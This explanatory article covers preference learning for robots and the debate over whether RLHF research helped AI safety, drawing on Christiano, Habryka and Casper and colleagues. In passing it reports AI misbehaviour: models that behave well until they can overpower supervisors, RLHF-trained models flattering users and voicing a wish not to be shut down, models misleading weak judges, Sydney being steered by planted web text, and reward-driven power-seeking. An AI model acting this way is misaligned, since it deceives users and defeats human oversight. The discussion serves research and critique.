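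In PEBBLE, a simulated Hopper learned to do backflips from 50 human comparisons, down from 900 in 2017, and a simulated four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. As in 2017, the evidence for these behaviours was video. For tasks with a known reward, including opening doors and drawers with a simulated arm, a program made the comparisons. None of the experiments used real robots.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov, Knox and colleagues, 2023) removed the reward model and reinforcement learning, as DPO had done for text. DPO's derivation doesn't carry over directly, because the unknown term Z(x) cancels only when both samples start from the same prompt, and two clips of a robot usually start in different situations. The researchers solved this by assuming that people judge clips by regret. When a policy also earns a reward for varied behaviour, the logarithm of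 the best policy's probability for an action is proportional to that action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret. Adding up these logarithms over a clip therefore gives a score with no unknown term, which can be compared across starting points.

The main tests used six tasks for a simulated robot arm, with up to 20,000 clips and a program that compared them by regret. The method usually matched or beat methods that first learned a reward. Since the program followed the same rule that the method assumes people use, these results don't show how well the method handles people's actual choices.

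*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced human labellers with an AI judge in robotics as well. A person described the goal in a sentence, such as folding a cloth diagonally. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then compared pairs of images from the robot's attempts and chose the one closer to the goal. A reward model learned from those choices in the usual way. The method outperformed earlier ways of getting rewards from pretrained models on simulated tasks that included opening a drawer, folding cloth and straightening a rope. Like a human labeller with one camera angle, the judge can't detect a failure that doesn't show in the image.

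### Pretrained robot policies

Comparisons were so effective for text because the starting policy already behaved sensibly. Robots had no such policy until recently, but vision-language-action models now provide one. These models learn from images, text and many recorded demonstrations, and they produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. A robot with such a policy may fumble a cup, but it does reach for it, so its attempts are worth comparing and there is a reason to keep the policy close to the original during further training.

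Robotics researchers have borrowed methods from language models. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) has people assist a robot while it works, then uses the recorded actions for preference training. *VISTA* (2026) uses preference optimisation to make a policy's movements depend more closely on what the camera shows. The preferred behaviour is following a visual track, so the preference concerns how well the policy uses its input, not what a particular person likes.

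Every robot was simulated in the 2017 experiments and in PEBBLE, but some later work has moved beyond simulation. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) collected preferences in real-world experiments and fine-tuned the policies that controlled the robots.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses "preference" in a different sense, to mean a way of carrying out a task, such as where to grasp an object or how to move around an obstacle. The policy learns these preferences from labelled demonstrations rather than from comparisons between attempts. Demonstrations of a new task usually have no labels, and ordinary fine-tuning on them produced a policy that completed the task 88.0% of the time but followed the requested preference only 59.4% of the time.

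The researchers therefore trained the same network to recognise preferences as well as follow them, so that it could label the new demonstrations itself. It recognised preferences with 96.4% accuracy. The resulting policy followed the requested preference 84.8% of the time and completed the task 89.2% of the time. All these results come from simulation. As in AI feedback, a model supplies the labels, but the robot learns by imitation, and a person still has to say which preference it should follow.

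Pretrained policies have thus made the language techniques usable on robots, but they are still harder to use there than on language models. One technical obstacle is that DPO needs the probability that the policy gives to each action. Some robot models produce movements one token at a time, as a language model produces text, and give this probability directly. Others start from random noise and refine it into a movement, which makes the probability much harder to calculate. The 2025 work on action preferences tested only token-by-token models.

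The larger obstacle is the time each physical attempt takes. Language models gained most from fresh answers, and they can write dozens to the same prompt within seconds. A robot has to carry out every attempt in real time, and somebody has to put the objects back before the next one. The 2020 summariser wrote a million summaries during reinforcement learning. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, a single robot would need almost two years of continuous work for a million attempts.

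## Did taking the method to language models help AI safety?

Researchers who share the safety aims behind the method disagree about whether applying it to language models helped. It gave safety researchers a working technique to study and build on, but it also made language models more useful as products, which may have brought dangerous systems closer. Any estimate of how much closer depends on guesses about what other developers would have done without it.

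### Christiano's case for the work

Paul Christiano defended his part in the research two months after ChatGPT's release, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Since 2015 he had believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from AI, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and perhaps fail completely, for two reasons. People find it hard to judge an action's consequences, and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its supervisors, then act too quickly for anyone to correct it.

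Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. More ambitious schemes such as amplification also learn from expensive judgements, so he could not build those. He hoped that if a simple version worked, others would start working on its flaws.

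Language was part of the plan before GPT-2 existed. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype with an older kind of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and an amplification prototype around the end of that year. He later estimated that both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

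His main reason for starting with a simple method is that few people will work on a hypothetical flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Building it also lets researchers test predictions about how it will fail. He argued that much of the earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF solves, and was needed only if RLHF turned out to require far too much human feedback.

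The engineering experience was useful too, because debate and recursive reward modelling build on the same parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, often dismissed such plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano disagreed. He thought people could build complicated systems in small steps, learning from each one.

These arguments do not justify every project on RLHF. Christiano rejected "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wanted each project to address an important failure. He favoured work on questions whose answers people can't easily judge, on rare but very costly failures, and on models that seem to have information they don't give their users. By this standard, work that only makes an assistant's answers more popular is not safety research.

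### How much did ChatGPT speed up AI development?

The main objection is that more useful AI systems earn more money, which pays for more capable and more dangerous ones. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in the comments on Christiano's post. He guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to extra investment in AI capabilities on the order of $10 billion, because it raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

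Christiano first called the figure unreasonable, but he and Habryka were using different definitions of investment. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He assumed that the total varies by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depends on how well AI products do. That part comes to $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of it. Christiano then accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment, defined this broadly, by 2% to 5%.

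They still disagreed about the consequences. The table lists their views, which are all guesses about what would have happened otherwise. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner will AGI arrive because of ChatGPT's release? | One to four weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF? | Little, since supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
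| Would others have developed RLHF anyway? | Yes, but later | Doubtful that they would have done so as soon |

Habryka's estimate is higher partly because he assumed this money would advance AGI three to five times as much as average AI spending. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition. If at least half the effect came from RLHF, his figures imply that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

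Christiano also doubted that a delay would have been worth much. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he put less value on time gained earlier.

Habryka worried about the number of competitors as well as the speed. He thought regulation would be much harder to introduce with both Google and Microsoft committed to the race. Another commenter suggested it might be easier, because large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and sudden breakthroughs can increase public support for regulation.

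### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

RLHF was one of several differences between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT also started from a more capable GPT-3.5 model and learned from conversations that labellers had written, and OpenAI offered it free in a chat window. Habryka overstated RLHF's role when he began from the claim that it was approximately the only difference. Christiano thought that the conversational design, easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become all mattered much more than RLHF.

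Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, also credited ChatGPT's free chat interface. She guessed that a model trained by imitation and steered with careful prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much. Matthew Barnett disagreed because he had tested an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. He acknowledged that he might have prompted the older model badly.

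The commenters looked for a cleaner comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who used the models most days had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but text-davinci-002 also used a new pretrained model.

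The comparison is a poor test of human feedback as a whole, because text-davinci-002 had already learned to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. At best it measures the effect of adding PPO and a reward model, since OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

The InstructGPT experiments offer better evidence. Labellers preferred the final model 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, which is a larger advantage than Christiano's claim that imitation "works nearly as well" suggests. But his claim was about revenue, and the preference rate doesn't show how many customers OpenAI would have lost with the weaker model.

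One commenter guessed that RLHF matters more for preventing bad answers than for improving good ones. If so, it could strongly affect whether a company is willing to release a chatbot, even if it hardly changes the average answer. Habryka found support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka considered Sydney commercially unviable and concluded that the lack of RLHF was the reason.

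Other commenters replied that Microsoft might have trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither used RLHF. Sydney also read web pages, so people could publish text designed to influence it. People were only guessing how Sydney was trained, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the value of RLHF.

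More recent views have not settled the question. Lambert's 2026 judgement that preference training mainly shapes style fits Christiano's view that RLHF adds little to the abilities that make AI dangerous. It also fits Habryka's view, because an agreeable style may be what makes a chatbot sell.

### Would other developers have built it anyway?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 anyway and developed RLHF "or something else equally good". Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if somebody had persuaded him that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

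Habryka wanted examples from companies without ties to OpenAI's researchers. He argued that the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He put this interval at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind's Sparrow is not an independent example either, because DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper and Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI.

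The work of Kreutzer's and Böhm's teams supports Christiano's argument better, but both teams trained models for single tasks, so it is uncertain when anyone would have extended the method to general instructions.

Once OpenAI had applied the method to language models, its commercial value was easy to see. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon after the InstructGPT paper, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities, because a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3 had performed as well. Competitors would probably have copied the method from then on. The safety researchers may therefore have brought its use forward by a few years at most, though this is also a guess.

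If others would soon have built RLHF, building it first did less harm but also less good. One commenter concluded that Christiano's work would then have made no difference. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters in most of science. Building RLHF early gave researchers a head start on the next problem. It also encouraged developers to use a method with an explicit reward that they could change, instead of a collection of quick fixes.

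### Did it lead to better oversight?

Christiano thought the most compelling argument against the work's impact was that safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches better suited to small models. Most methods meant to follow RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and started working only with later models. He had expected debate and the splitting of tasks to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary scale by a factor of about 100.

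Some of the intended successors followed. The book-summarising project, WebGPT, Sparrow and *Constitutional AI* all helped labellers or replaced some of their judgements. All four still trained a reward model on judgements, which supports Christiano's claim that more ambitious methods would share parts with RLHF. None tested whether people can supervise a system that understands a task far better than they do.

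RLHF also let researchers study failures such as over-optimisation and sycophancy. Christiano had claimed such research as one of the benefits, although RLHF itself partly caused some of these failures.

### Does training on approval hide problems?

A model trained on human approval learns to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people, but it can still behave badly in ways they don't notice. Critics therefore worry that RLHF removes the visible signs of a problem without fixing its cause, giving developers a false sense of security.

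Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. They can also let weak judges supervise a model and have stronger judges check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors. He did not believe that withholding RLHF would have forced developers to find deeper solutions, because they could have tried many other superficial fixes first.

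In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Users' approval had helped to hide the sycophancy from an experienced developer, which supports part of the critics' case. But the fault became obvious within days of release, so the episode is weaker evidence about problems that users would not notice.

Another commenter thought it safer to steer a pretrained model with prompts alone. The commenter argued that such a model approximates the text people write, and that training it to be more polite, for instance, might change its other behaviour unpredictably. Christiano answered that supervised fine-tuning also causes nearly all of these differences, and he saw no reason why a model that predicts human demonstrators should be more dangerous than one that predicts web text. He agreed, however, that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even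 if it gets those ratings by damaging their judgement.

The available evidence doesn't clearly separate the effects of RLHF from those of pretraining. Casper and colleagues report that models trained with RLHF have flattered users and expressed a wish not to be shut down. But sycophancy also occurs in pretrained models, and they say it is unclear how much RLHF is to blame.

### Which limits are fundamental?

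Six months after Christiano's post, Casper and colleagues collected the known problems with RLHF. The table shows how many they consider tractable within RLHF and how many they consider fundamental.

| Part of the method | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including careless mistakes and malicious labellers | 4, including tasks too difficult for people to judge |
| Reward model | 1, the difficulty and cost of evaluating it | 4, including the use of one score for people who disagree |
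| Policy | 4, including a loss of variety in its answers | 2, including learning the wrong goal from correct rewards |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2, including errors that build up in new comparisons | 0 |

A fundamental problem is that every form of feedback leaves out some information about what labellers value. Suppose labellers always value one kind of answer at 1. They notice the merits of a second kind only 40% of the time, and value it at 10 when they do and at 0 when they don't. They therefore value the second kind at 4 on average, yet they choose the first 60% of the time. As a result, the Bradley-Terry rule gives the first kind the higher score, and training favours it. Numerical ratings would preserve the size of the difference but would be less consistent.

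A correct reward may also have unwanted effects. If people give a question-answering model low ratings on difficult subjects, the model could get more reward by steering them towards easier ones. Casper and colleagues present this as a small-scale version of power-seeking, in which a system gains influence because it helps the system achieve its goal.

Casper and colleagues themselves call the boundary between the two labels "soft". They class careless mistakes as tractable, although nobody can eliminate them entirely. They also acknowledge that many of the problems affect machine learning in general. For example, a policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards even when those rewards come from a program that checks its answers rather than from human feedback. Their list is therefore good evidence that RLHF is insufficient, but it doesn't show that RLHF is more dangerous than the alternatives.

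Christiano had already accepted that people struggle to judge consequences and that models may mislead them. He was less sure that these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society. He thought most arguments that the method will fail apply only to systems beyond human level, and that it is unclear how far beyond. He also regarded many possible remedies, such as AI assistance for human judges, as improvements to the same basic approach. The disagreement over "fundamental" limits is therefore partly about how much a method can change and still count as RLHF.

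The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano mainly defended RLHF as a step towards better methods, while Casper and colleagues mainly worried about its use to align systems already on the market. For those systems, they recommend combining several safety measures with different weaknesses, so that one can catch failures that another misses. They warn that such measures may be hard to find, because many alternatives share RLHF's problems.

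They also want companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF. Their forum announcement, *open problems and fundamental limitations of rlhf*, argues that a sustained commitment to transparency, for example towards auditors, would make RLHF research safer. But developers have since disclosed less about their labelling than OpenAI did for InstructGPT.
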